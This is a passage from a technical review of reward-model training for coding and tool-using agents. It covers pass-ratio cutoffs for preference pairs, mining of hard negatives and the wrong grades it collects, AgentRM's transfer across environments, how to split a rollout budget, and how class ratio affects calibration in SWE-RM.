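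| CodeScaler, all tests | 24.80 | 33.94 | 75.90 | 19.61 | 38.56 |
| CodeScaler, above 0.7 | 24.20 | 35.04 | 71.09 | 21.44 | 37.94 |

They also had each version choose the best of eight programs:

| Reward model | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | CodeForces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler, all tests | 41.29 | 36.82 | 80.09 | 13.33 | 42.88 |
| CodeScaler, above 0.7 | 40.84 | 35.88 | 79.64 | 13.28 | 42.41 |

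The strict rule has the higher average both times. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the looser rule's labels, because tests don't cover everything and a program with a high pass ratio may still contain logical errors. The looser rule also counts programs that are known to be wrong as successes, since a program with a pass ratio of 0.75 has failed a quarter of its tests. Under that rule, the reward model never learns to prefer a fully correct program to a near miss.

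The differences are small, though. In the training results, the strict rule's whole advantage comes from MBPP, a set of short and relatively easy Python problems. On the other three benchmarks, the looser rule averages 26.9 and the strict rule 26.1. In the best-of-eight results, the strict rule scores higher on every benchmark, but only by 0.47 points on average, and the paper gives no error bars. Elsewhere the paper reports a best-of-eight average of 44.15 for what appears to be the same strict model, so its figures vary by more than the gap between the rules.

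The looser rule may have done better on CodeContests and CodeForces because it creates more pairs on hard problems. Suppose none of eight programs passes every test, but two have a pass ratio of 0.8 and the other six are below 0.7. The strict rule counts all eight as failures and creates no pairs, while the looser rule creates 2 × 6 = 12. Both programs in each pair are wrong, but one passes more tests, so the pairs could still teach a reward model something about problems it would otherwise never see. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how many problems supplied pairs under each rule.

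The quality of the tests seems to have mattered more than the cutoff. A reward model trained on rollouts from problems with verified tests gave a CodeForces result of 15.95 when used as the reward on a third set of problems. Training it on rollouts from problems with machine-written tests instead gave 11.58. The two training sets also contain different problems, so the tests may not explain the whole drop.

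### AceCoder: requiring a gap between the two programs

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, avoided close comparisons altogether. Write s for the pass ratio of the preferred program and t for that of the rejected one. They kept a pair only if

s > 0.8, t > 0 and s − t > 0.4

| Preferred program | Rejected program | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.40 | Yes, although both programs are wrong |
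| 1.00 | 0.95 | No, the gap is too small |
| 1.00 | 0 | No, the rejected program passes nothing |

Since s can't exceed 1, the rejected program always has a pass ratio below 0.6. Programs A and B could therefore be the preferred program in a pair but never the rejected one. Zeng and colleagues left out programs with a pass ratio of zero because many had only a small syntax error or a missing package. With 16 programs per question, the rule produced about 300,000 pairs from 46,618 questions and none from the rest.

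This caution makes sense because a language model wrote the tests, about 20 for each question. The team dropped those that a stronger model's program failed, which left about 16. If each remaining test had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a correct program would fail at least one of them 56% of the time and count as a failure under the strict CodeScaler rule. To become the rejected program under the AceCoder rule, it would have to fail at least seven of the 16, which would happen less than once in 100,000 times.

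Zeng and colleagues also found that dropping bad tests raised the average success rate when the reward model chose among 16 programs, from 45.2% to 47.7% for programs written by Llama 8B and from 56.6% to 57.6% for those written by a stronger coding model.

The choice of rule therefore depends on how reliable the tests are. If they are reliable, a single failure is good evidence that a program is wrong, so the closest pairs are usable. A minimum gap protects the labels from errors in unreliable tests, but it also removes the near misses. The CodeScaler experiment doesn't settle whether the gap itself helps, because its looser version changed which programs count as successes and the paper mentions no minimum gap.

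### Plan-RewardBench: making failures out of good rollouts

An agent may produce few near misses on its own, and on an always-passed task it produces no failures at all. Researchers can make some by damaging a successful rollout. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, did this for Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of rollouts by agents that use software tools. Each pair contains a better and a worse rollout on the same task. The worse ones have three sources:

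- **Natural failures** come from running several models with varied prompts and settings. Typical mistakes are choosing the wrong tool or following an outdated plan.
- **Rule-based errors** follow a template, such as dropping a budget limit, getting a sum wrong, or repeating a failed tool call without changing it.
- **Minimal edits** start from a top-scoring rollout. A language model rewrites a little of the agent's text to introduce one fault and leaves the recorded tool calls and results alone.

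Suppose a user lowers a hotel budget from $900 to $600 halfway through a conversation, and the agent recommends a $550 hotel from its search results. A minimal edit could replace it with an $850 hotel from the same results. The rollout would read just as well, and a reward model would have to track the new budget to detect the fault.

The benchmark's rollouts are 70% natural, 22% minimal edits and 8% rule-based errors. No test suite grades these tasks, so three language-model judges scored each rollout from 1 to 5. The team dropped cases that stayed ambiguous after a further review, then kept only pairs for which a separate direct comparison confirmed the order. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs and mostly agreed with each other, though least often on planning tasks.

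The team tested six reward models that give each rollout a score, along with general language models that read both rollouts and choose one. The table shows how often they preferred the better rollout, in percent, where guessing would give 50:

| Type of task | Pairs | Average of six reward models | Best reward model | Best general language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one turn, easy | 144 | 69.7 | 79.9 | 84.6 |
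| Planning, one turn, hard | 158 | 68.1 | 74.1 | 74.8 |
| Planning, several turns, easy | 109 | 67.7 | 73.9 | 75.0 |
| Planning, several turns, hard | 73 | 59.4 | 66.2 | 68.8 |
| Recovering from errors | 361 | 65.3 | 75.4 | 74.9 |
| Tools irrelevant or missing | 275 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 75.6 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 54.7 | 58.5 | 84.8 |

On hard planning tasks with several turns, two of the six reward models scored 49% and 53%, close to guessing. With only 73 pairs, each model's score on these tasks has a standard error of five or six points, so the order of the better models is uncertain. The reward models did best relative to the language models on recovery from errors, where the rollout contains explicit error messages.

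"Hard" tasks in these results are longer and have more constraints, but their two rollouts aren't necessarily more alike. Wang and colleagues separate close pairs, whose judge scores differ by one point, from pairs with a wider gap, but the main results combine them. We therefore can't infer from the drop between easy and hard tasks how much harder near misses are to detect.

Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench carried over to choosing between attempts. On another tool-use benchmark, an agent made four attempts at each task. Choosing at random scored 49.3, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5. One of the six reward models reached 52.1, and the language model with the best Plan-RewardBench average reached 55.1.

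The paper recommends the same recipe for training data but tests only existing models. The recipe could be safer for coding tasks, because a trainer could change one line of a passing fix and rerun the tests. If the altered fix fails, the trainer has a near miss on a task the agent always passes, and the tests have confirmed the label. The main risk is that the reward model learns to recognise the editor's habits instead of the faults. Wang and colleagues discarded edits that left obvious traces in length or formatting, and mixing in natural failures should also help.

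Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) use a similar method for math problems that a model always gets right. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, they label a step by how much it raises a model's probability of the correct answer compared with four wrong answers. The wrong answers normally come from the model itself, but when it keeps answering an easy problem correctly, they create them by flipping a sign or swapping an operator.

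### A thousand close pairs from 66,000 coding rollouts

Close pairs can also come from existing rollouts, but this means discarding nearly all of them. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) filtered 66,000 coding rollouts down to about 1,000 pairs. Two rollouts could form a pair only if they started from the same version of the same repository and changed the same function or class in the same file, in response to different but related bug reports. The team masked the edits, which would have given the answer away. A language model then rejected pairs with superficial clues or ambiguous labels, and people inspected the uncertain cases.

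These aren't passes and failures on one task, and Xu and colleagues used them to train an agent instead of a reward model. The agent sees a bug report, its correct fix and both rollouts, and learns to pick the rollout that supports the fix. One 8B agent solved 30.2% of SWE-bench Verified when this exercise was added to reinforcement learning, compared with 28.0% when it was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

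When the team used the same pairs as ordinary training examples, without having the model choose between rollouts, the gain largely disappeared. In one supervised version, the agent solved none of its test tasks. So the near-identical pairs helped only when the objective made the model compare them. This gives some support for using a pairwise loss with near misses, but only by analogy, because the team trained agents rather than reward models.

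Pass-fail pairs are easier to collect for a reward model, because two attempts at the same task already share a repository and a bug report. A trainer could keep only the pairs in which both attempts also edit the same function. But if the tests are too narrow, as in the pylint task, two equally good fixes can get opposite grades and become one of the most similar pairs in the dataset.

### Why mining collects wrong grades

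Mining for hard negatives means searching the failed rollouts for those that the reward model scores highest. When one of these gets a high score, either the reward model or the grade is wrong. As the reward model improves, the error becomes more likely to be in the grade.

Take 1,000 rollouts that the tests marked as failures, of which 50 are actually correct. The trainer mines every rollout that scores above some cutoff:

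| Reward model | Correct rollouts above cutoff | Real failures above cutoff | Rollouts mined | Share wrongly graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 50% of 50 = 25 | 50% of 950 = 475 | 500 | 5% |
| Fair | 80% of 50 = 40 | 10% of 950 = 95 | 135 | 30% |
| Good | 95% of 50 = 47.5 | 2% of 950 = 19 | 66.5 | 71% |

The overall error rate is 5% in every row. With the good reward model, though, most of the mined "failures" are correct rollouts, and training on them would teach it to give low scores to good work. In terms of odds,

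odds of a wrong grade after mining = odds before mining × (share of correct rollouts above cutoff / share of real failures above cutoff)

A high score from the fair model raises the odds that a rollout is correct from 1:19 to 8:19, because the model is eight times as likely to give a high score to a correct rollout as to a real failure.

*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) measured this effect in a model that answers questions about images. An audit of 100 mined failures found 37 wrong labels. Among pairs of questions that hadn't gone through mining, the author's answers disagreed with the stored labels 16.6% of the time. Some of those disagreements may be the author's mistakes, but if they are all counted as wrong labels, mining roughly tripled the odds of a wrong label. Training on the mined failures without checking them lowered accuracy on a separately labelled test from 87.4% to 80.8%.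 Training on failures that had passed a check did 11.6 points better than training on unchecked ones.

Faulty tests make this a practical concern for coding agents too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own graders. Of these, 24 rejected correct work, and in all but one case the researchers had at first blamed the model.

Wrong grades also cluster by task. If one problem has a wrong answer key and the model solves it correctly 600 times in 1,000, the dataset gains 600 convincing solutions labeled wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper that introduced PRM800K, tried choosing the most convincing wrong solutions either within each problem or across the whole dataset. Choosing across the dataset could fill the selection with solutions to a single faulty problem, while a limit per problem restricts how many that problem can contribute.

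The problem is milder without mining but still occurs, because the loss already gives more weight to confident mistakes. In pointwise training, the size of the gradient on a failed rollout's score equals the rollout's predicted probability of passing. If the predictions average 0.9 for the 50 wrongly graded rollouts and 0.1 for the 950 real failures, the wrongly graded rollouts contribute 45 of the 140 units of gradient, or 32%, despite being 5% of the rollouts graded as failures.

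### Checks that help

The most direct remedy is to grade the mined rollouts again with a different kind of check, such as extra tests or a careful reading of the code. Rerunning the same tests won't help because, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, a test suite's errors don't vary randomly between attempts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in mathematics that used a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based grader had rejected.

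Mining keeps this practical because only the selected rollouts need checking. Suppose a second check removes 90% of the wrongly graded rollouts and mistakenly removes 5% of the real failures. For the fair reward model, this leaves 4 wrong grades and about 90 real failures, so 4% of the mined set is wrong. For the good reward model, 21% is still wrong. A better reward model therefore needs a better check, preferably one that doesn't rely on the same model or a closely related one, which may share its mistakes.

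PRM800K included such a check. The automatic grader had wrongly rejected some of the solutions that reached the labellers, who could mark every step of these as sound. The team also tested its labellers on 30 questions before they started and kept slipping in questions with known answers as they worked. A pipeline that mines rollouts and trains directly on the test results lacks this human check.

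Another approach is to leave out the failures that the reward model gets most confidently wrong. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained a reward model that writes a comparison of two answers before choosing one. They first had a much larger model judge all the pairs, and discarded those where it disagreed with the label. They then had the reward model judge each pair in a held-back portion eight times, and used the pairs it got right two to six times for reinforcement learning.

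A pair that the model gets right half the time has a 93% chance of passing this filter, while a pair that it gets right 5% of the time has a 6% chance. Many wrongly labelled pairs would be like the second, because a model that reliably picks the better answer will keep disagreeing with a wrong label. The filter also removes easy pairs, as a difficulty filter removes easy tasks. Chen and colleagues chose the range to find pairs near the model's decision boundary, and their experiments don't test the filter separately.

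The loss can also limit the harm from wrong labels. Xu and colleagues clip the gap between the two scores, so a pair stops affecting training once the gap is large in either direction. Their aim was to keep large gaps from dominating training, but clipping also reduces the effect of mislabeled pairs. If the rollout labeled worse scores 5 points higher, the gradient of the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.993, close to its maximum of 1. With clipping at 3, the gradient is zero.

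Both methods also discard real mistakes that the reward model makes confidently, and these failures are the most likely to win a best-of-k selection. A second check can keep them, so it is worth the extra work when the reward model will choose among many attempts.

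## AgentRM: how far a reward model carries over to new environments

If an agent fails every task in an environment, filtering and balancing can't produce the contrast that a reward model needs. A reward model trained in other environments might help if what it learned still applies. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in nine text-based environments, six of them new to the reward model. The reward model improved the agent's average results there, but a 2026 study of a much smaller reward model found no such transfer.

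### Three training environments and nine test environments

The training tasks came from WebShop (shopping on a simulated website), ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). Xia and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 agent on expert demonstrations for about a quarter of the tasks. That agent then explored the other 12,092 tasks to produce data for the reward model, also an 8B Llama 3.

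In the main test, a Llama agent without the fine-tuning made five attempts at each task, and the reward model picked one. The scores below mostly measure progress, the percentage of a task's goal that the agent achieved, though Maze counts only complete success. "One attempt" means the agent always took its most likely action. The "judge" is an 8B language model prompted to choose the best of the five attempts but not trained to do so.

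| Environment | Test tasks | One attempt | Judge | AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (trained on) | 200 | 57.8 | 55.6 | 62.4 |
| ALFWorld (trained on) | 134 | 51.1 | 59.0 | 67.7 |
| ScienceWorld (trained on) | 90 | 48.5 | 29.3 | 50.1 |
| BabyAI, navigation | 112 | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Jericho, text adventures | 20 | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL, planning games | 60 | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
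| Maze | 25 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| ToolQuery, looking up data | 60 | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| ToolOperation, editing lists and sheets | 40 | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| Average, weighted by tasks | | 52.7 | 52.1 | 61.5 |

When environments are weighted by their number of tasks, choosing among attempts with the reward model beats a single attempt by about 10 points in the six new environments and 8 in the three training ones. But BabyAI accounts for two-thirds of the gain in the new environments, and Xia and colleagues note that it resembles ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, which were used in training. Without BabyAI, the gain in new environments is about 5 points, much of it from solving seven more mazes. On PDDL, choosing with the reward model did worse than a single attempt.

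The results don't include a random choice among the five attempts, which would be a better baseline. An agent that samples its actions may do worse on average than one that always takes the most likely action, so the reward model may have chosen better than chance even on PDDL.

### Graded targets from a search tree

If a reward model learns from single outcomes, every step of a failed rollout gets a target of 0, including the good steps before the mistake. Xia and colleagues instead estimated how promising each intermediate state was. A state consists of the task and everything that has happened so far. For each task, they built a tree of states by repeating four steps 40 times:

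1. **Select:** start at the beginning of the task and follow the most promising branch until it ends.
2. **Expand:** sample five next actions there and merge any that are identical.
3. **Simulate:** from each new state, let the agent finish the task once and record the result.
4. **Update:** average the new results into the value of every state along the branch.

The selection step gives each possible next state a priority of

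V + 0.5 × √(ln N_parent / (1 + N))

where V is the state's value so far, N is its number of visits, and N_parent is the number of visits to the state before it. If N_parent is 12, a state with a value of 0.6 and ten visits gets 0.84, while one with a value of 0.3 and one visit gets 0.86. The search tries the second because it knows so little about it.

The update is a running average:

new V = (V × N + sum of the new states' values) / (N + number of new states)

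Suppose the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk and has found a mug. The one simulated completion from that point succeeded, so V = 1 and N = 1. The search then tries five different next actions and simulates a completion from each. Two succeed, so the new value is (1 × 1 + 2) / (1 + 5) = 0.5. The state after washing the mug might end up with a value of 0.8, and the state after putting it down dirty with 0.1, so two states in the same failed rollout can have different targets.

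Xia and colleagues dropped states with fewer than three visits and trained the reward model to predict the values of the remaining states with a squared-error loss. The search visits branches more often when they are going well, so the values aren't plain pass rates. The loss is pointwise, so the reward model can still lower it by recognising easy tasks.

Averaging creates no contrast if every finish in the tree gets the same result. However, 40 rounds of up to five finishes give the agent up to 200 attempts at a task. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time, compared with 15% for eight attempts. The real finishes are not fully independent because they share early steps. WebShop and ScienceWorld also give partial credit, so finishes in their trees can score differently even if none fully succeeds.

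The team also trained a reward model on 16 complete rollouts per task, using the scoring formula from Yuan and colleagues' mathematics study. This model averaged 54.7, compared with 61.5 for the tree-trained model. The two models differ in scoring formula as well as data, so the tree may not explain the whole gap.

### What 4,000 states cost

Trained on only 4,000 states, the reward model averaged 57.6, compared with 52.1 for the untrained judge. The judge is a weak baseline, since a single attempt without selection scored 52.7. Xia and colleagues report that the score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training states, up to 353,000. If 61.5 is the result for the full set, each doubling of the data added about 0.6 points on average.

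The number of states doesn't show how many rollouts the dataset required. Each state's target averages several simulated finishes, and the search may have run up to 200 finishes on that state's task. A team that could run only 4,000 rollouts could not build the same dataset.

The small set may also contain few states from the same task to compare. If the team drew the 4,000 states at random, they would come from roughly 3,400 tasks, with only one state from most of them. The reward model would then have learned mainly by comparing states across tasks, as Yuan and colleagues' model did with one solution per problem.

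The curve also doesn't show whether to collect more tasks or more rollouts per task next. Xia and colleagues didn't vary the number of rollouts per task while holding the total fixed, or the number of tasks while holding the search effort per task fixed.

### Training on one environment at a time

An earlier experiment in the same paper trained a separate reward model on each of the three environments. The table gives the change in score, in points, when each one chose among five attempts:

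| Trained on | Tested on WebShop | Tested on ALFWorld | Tested on ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| ALFWorld | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

The average gain was 10 points in the training environment and 4 elsewhere. The reward model trained on WebShop even did slightly better on ScienceWorld than the one trained on ScienceWorld. Fine-tuning the agent itself on one environment lowered its scores in the others by 8 to 44 points. However, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found mostly positive transfer when agents were trained with reinforcement learning.

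The reward model trained only on ALFWorld was the weakest. Xia and colleagues suggest this may be because ALFWorld grades only success or failure. A shortage of tasks doesn't explain it, since ALFWorld supplied more than twice as many as ScienceWorld. In most of the nine test environments, the reward model trained on all three training environments did better than those trained on one. The paper attributes this to the variety of tasks, but it doesn't mention giving the models equal amounts of data, so some of the advantage may come from more data.

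In another test, the team retrained the reward model without any ALFWorld data. The agent's ALFWorld results stayed at exactly 54.5% success and 67.7% progress. That would be excellent transfer, but retraining usually changes at least a few choices, so an exact match on both measures is a little suspicious.

The reward model also raised the average scores of agents that hadn't produced its training data. A 70B Llama agent's average rose from 62.4 to 74.9, a larger gain than the 8B agent's. A 14B Qwen agent's average rose by 7 points, but its score in the ToolQuery environment fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

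### A smaller reward model that did not transfer

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Its reward model, Precog-RM, is a small network that reads numerical summaries of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. For each new task, it needs a few graded rollouts. It averages the passes into one point and the failures into another, then scores a new rollout by its distance from each. It therefore works only on tasks that have both passing and failing rollouts.

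Gill and colleagues tested it on customer service, function calling (choosing and using software functions) and medical diagnosis. The table shows within-task AUC on new tasks, with four passes and four failures as examples for each:

| Trained on | Customer service | Function calling | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.923 | 0.745 | 0.619 |
| Function calling | 0.763 | 0.879 | 0.617 |
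| Diagnosis | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
| All three | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

After training on one kind of task, Precog-RM did worse than an untrained network on the other two kinds. It transferred better between agents. On agents absent from the training data, its AUC averaged 0.795 after training on one agent and 0.835 after training on two. The second figure is close to the 0.86 for agents that were in the training data. All the agents attempted the same tasks, so the improvement came from adding agents rather than new tasks.

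AgentRM may transfer better because it starts from an 8B language model that already contains some knowledge of shopping, chores and puzzles. Precog-RM is also compared with a stronger baseline, since even the untrained network gets eight graded examples of each task. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

Training in the target environment is still the safer choice if the agent passes often enough there. *MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B verifier on 5,681 rollouts from medical coding tasks and used it on the same kinds of tasks. The agent solved 17.0% of tasks with one attempt and 41.7% when the verifier chose among 16 attempts, close to the 45.0% it solved at least once in those 16.

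### Splitting 800 rollouts

Any team collecting data in a new environment has to decide how many tasks to use and how many attempts to make at each. With B rollouts in total, m tasks and n attempts per task,

B = m × n

At a pass rate p, the earlier formulas for mixed tasks and pass–fail pairs give these expected numbers for 800 rollouts:

| Attempts per task | Tasks | Mixed tasks, p = 5% | Pairs, p = 5% | Mixed tasks, p = 50% | Pairs, p = 50% |
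|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 38.0 | 38 | 200.0 | 200 |
| 4 | 200 | 37.1 | 114 | 175.0 | 600 |
| 8 | 100 | 33.7 | 266 | 99.2 | 1,400 |
| 16 | 50 | 28.0 | 570 | 50.0 | 3,000 |

With a fixed budget of 800 rollouts, more attempts per task never produce more mixed tasks. At a 5% pass rate, going from two attempts to 16 loses only 10 of the 38 mixed tasks and raises the number of rollouts in mixed tasks from 76 to 448. At a 50% pass rate, four attempts already put 700 rollouts in mixed tasks. Going to 16 adds only the last 100 and loses 125 of the 175 mixed tasks, so it is better to use the rollouts on new tasks.

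The pair counts overstate the value of extra attempts, because pairs on the same task share rollouts. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose each rollout adds independent noise with variance σ² to a comparison. A single pair then has a variance of 2σ². Comparing the average of k passes with the average of n − k failures has a variance of σ²(1/k + 1/(n − k)), so the pairs on that task are worth

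2k(n − k) / n independent pairs

By that count, one pass and 15 failures give 1.9 independent pairs instead of 15. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the whole budget gives 2Bp(1 − p)(n − 1)/n independent pairs. Going from two attempts per task to 16 raises this from 38 to 71 at a 5% pass rate and from 200 to 375 at 50%. Both are increases of 88%, but the number of mixed tasks falls by a quarter at 5% and by three-quarters at 50%. Eight attempts per task give 67 and 350 pairs, which is most of the increase.

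Extra failures can be useful because a larger group is more likely to include a near miss, but this model leaves that out. It also leaves out what the reward model learns from seeing more tasks.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a study of chat reward models, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) divided 600 responses to each prompt into 300 pairs so that no two pairs shared a response. Even so, the benefit of more data grew slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. By that rule, going from a thousand pairs to a million increases the gain by only 41%.

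The number of attempts can vary by task. Gill and colleagues first made ten attempts at each customer-service and function-calling task and dropped those that always passed or always failed. They kept 200 of 278 customer-service tasks and 200 of 400 function-calling tasks, then ran 50 rollouts on each. This avoids running 50 rollouts on a task the agent can't pass, but a task with a 5% pass rate has only a 40% chance of being kept.

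### Evidence from outside agent reward models

A direct test would be to train agent reward models on the same total number of rollouts while varying the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task. AgentRM, Precog-RM and MedAgentGym didn't do this, so the available evidence comes from related fields.

The closest match is a search-engine study, *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026), which divided a fixed number of relevance judgements between queries and documents. Concentrating the judgements on fewer queries worked better when the budget averaged two per query, but covering more queries worked better when it averaged ten. This fits the idea of making enough attempts at each task to get some contrast and then adding tasks.

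In mathematics, adding training problems can stop helping early. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026), a simple verifier trained on 64 solutions per problem did not improve when the number of problems doubled from 224 to 448. This also doubled the total number of solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra solutions to the same problems would have helped more, as they did for Yuan and colleagues.

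The best split between new tasks and more rollouts per task also depends on the cost of setting up a task. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound that strongly favours new prompts when every sample costs the same. If each prompt also has a setup cost, the best number of rollouts per prompt grows with the 2/3 power of the ratio of setup cost to rollout cost. For example, if the ratio is eight times as high, the best number of rollouts is four times as high. Setup costs can be high for coding tasks, which need a working environment and reliable tests. However, the bound doesn't account for the contrast between passes and failures on the same task, and one attempt per task would provide no pass–fail pairs.

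Adding environments can lower success rates, at least when training agents. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), each environment contributed 256 training samples. Success in the training environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. In new environments, it peaked at 36.4% with 60 and fell to 23.6% with 160. AgentRM did better when trained on three environments than on one, but that is therefore weak evidence that a reward model would keep improving with dozens more.

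## SWE-RM: class ratio, dataset size and calibration

By 2025, coding agents passed tasks often enough that researchers could, within limits, choose the class ratio of a training set. Shum and colleagues tested the effect of this choice in SWE-RM, a coding reward model released in December 2025 and published at ICLR 2026. The ratio had a large effect on calibration and little visible effect on ranking, roughly as probability theory predicts.

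### 400,000 rollouts from three agents

Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 rollouts from Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. They then removed incomplete rollouts, bad tool calls and every task that no rollout had solved, which left about 100,000 rollouts from roughly 170 repositories. They dropped the unsolved tasks because the cause is often an unfair test or an unclear description. They don't mention removing tasks that every rollout solved, and they don't report how many of the remaining tasks have both passing and failing rollouts.

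SWE-RM reads the whole rollout and the final code change, then answers YES or NO. Its score uses the same formula as SWE-Gym, σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no), where ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the log probabilities of the two answers. It can read 256,000 tokens. With SWE-Gym's limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the test rollouts, and the stronger agent solved 67.4% of tasks when SWE-RM chose among 32 attempts, barely more than the 67.0% it solved with a single attempt. With the full length, the agent solved 74.4%.

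For the tests, each agent made 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. AUC and calibration error are calculated over each agent's 16,000 pooled rollouts. The final SWE-RM raised Flash's score from 51.6% to 62.0% and Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

### Dataset size and sources

The size experiment used training sets of 500, 2,000, 5,000, 25,000 and 100,000 rollouts. With more than 20,000 rollouts, best-of-k results generally improved as k grew. With fewer than 5,000, they sometimes got worse as k grew. SWE-RM attributes this to inflated scores for unfamiliar rollouts, an explanation similar to the one Nebius gave for its first critic. Selection improved with more data up to about 25,000 rollouts and only slightly after that.

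Calibration kept improving for longer, though not steadily. Shum and colleagues report calibration errors of 0.481, 0.158, 0.232, 0.137 and 0.067 for the five dataset sizes, from smallest to largest. The error with 500 rollouts was about seven times the error with 100,000. The rise at 5,000 suggests that factors other than dataset size can affect calibration considerably.

Judging by the success rates, this test used Flash, which passes about half the time. Scoring every rollout 0.5 would give a calibration error of only 0.016, while scoring every rollout near 0 or every rollout near 1 would give an error of about 0.5. The model trained on 500 rollouts had an error of 0.481, so it was very confident and often wrong.

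SWE-RM drew each training set uniformly from all agents and sources, so larger sets probably had both more tasks and more rollouts per task. The experiment can't show which of the two helped.

Changing the source of the tasks had modest effects. Across seven sources and mixtures, best-of-32 ranged from 58.4% to 61.2% for Flash and from 70.0% to 72.0% for Max. Among single sources, SWE-rebench gave the best AUC and selection, and SWE-smith gave the best calibration. The final training set was mostly SWE-rebench, with some SWE-smith and SWE-Gym.

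### Class ratios from 2:1 to 1:8

In the ratio experiment, Shum and colleagues held the total number of rollouts fixed and varied the ratio of passes to failures. They stopped at 2:1 because they ran short of passes.

| Passes to failures | Best-of-32 (%), Flash | Best-of-32 (%), Max | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 |
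| 1:1 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 61.0 | 69.4 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 |

SWE-RM uses a class ratio of 2:1, which did best in five of the six columns. The exception is selection for Max, where 1:4 did best at 71.8%, but it solved only four more tasks than 2:1. For Flash, 2:1 solved only two more tasks than 1:4. AUC varies by less than 0.03 for either agent. Only calibration error changes much, and it is more than four times as high at 1:8 as at 2:1.

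### Why the ratio shifts the scores

A reward model learns how common passes are in its training data, and its scores will be off if passes are more or less common when it is used. Let t be the share of passes in training and u the share in use. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular rollout passed are, in training,

odds in training = t/(1 − t) × (chance of this rollout among passes / chance of this rollout among failures)

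In use, the first factor becomes u/(1 − u). If passes look the same in both settings, and so do failures, the second factor doesn't change. Dividing one equation by the other removes it:

odds in use = odds in training × [u/(1 − u)] / [t/(1 − t)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds in use = log-odds in training + log(u/(1 − u)) − log(t/(1 − t))

For a reward model trained at 1:8 and used on Max, the odds of a pass are 0.125 in training and 0.67/0.33 = 2.03 in use. To correct for this, every rollout's odds should be multiplied by the same factor, about 16, which adds 2.79 to the log-odds. For example, a score of 0.20 means odds of 0.25, which become 4.06 after correction, a probability of 0.80.

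*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives the same correction for studies of rare events such as wars, where researchers collect every war but only a sample of the peaceful cases. The correction changes only the intercept of the logistic regression, which is equivalent to adding a constant to ℓ_yes − ℓ_no in SWE-RM.

This reasoning relies mainly on the assumption that passes look the same in both settings, and that failures do too. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this always holds when the only change is to reweight the data by class. It may fail when the tasks or agents change too. King and Zeng give the example of a study that takes its liver cancer patients from one hospital and its healthy people from the whole country, so that the two groups also differ in whether they seek medical care. A reward-model dataset would have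 the same problem if most of its passes came from Claude and most of its failures from Flash, because the reward model could learn to recognise the agent.

A study of ovarian cancer prediction gives a clean test of the formula. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used a dataset where 19.2% of patients had cancer. They discarded patients without cancer until the classes were equal in size, trained a model on the remaining patients and tested it on patients with the original mix. According to the formula, the predicted log-odds of cancer should be too high by log(0.808/0.192) = 1.44. The measured excess was 1.50, with a 95% interval from 1.28 to 1.72. Without balancing, the average error in log-odds was close to zero.

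### Prediction and measurement in SWE-RM

The formula predicts that SWE-RM's calibration will be worst where the share of passes in the training data differs most from the agent's actual pass rate. The gap below is the absolute difference between the two.

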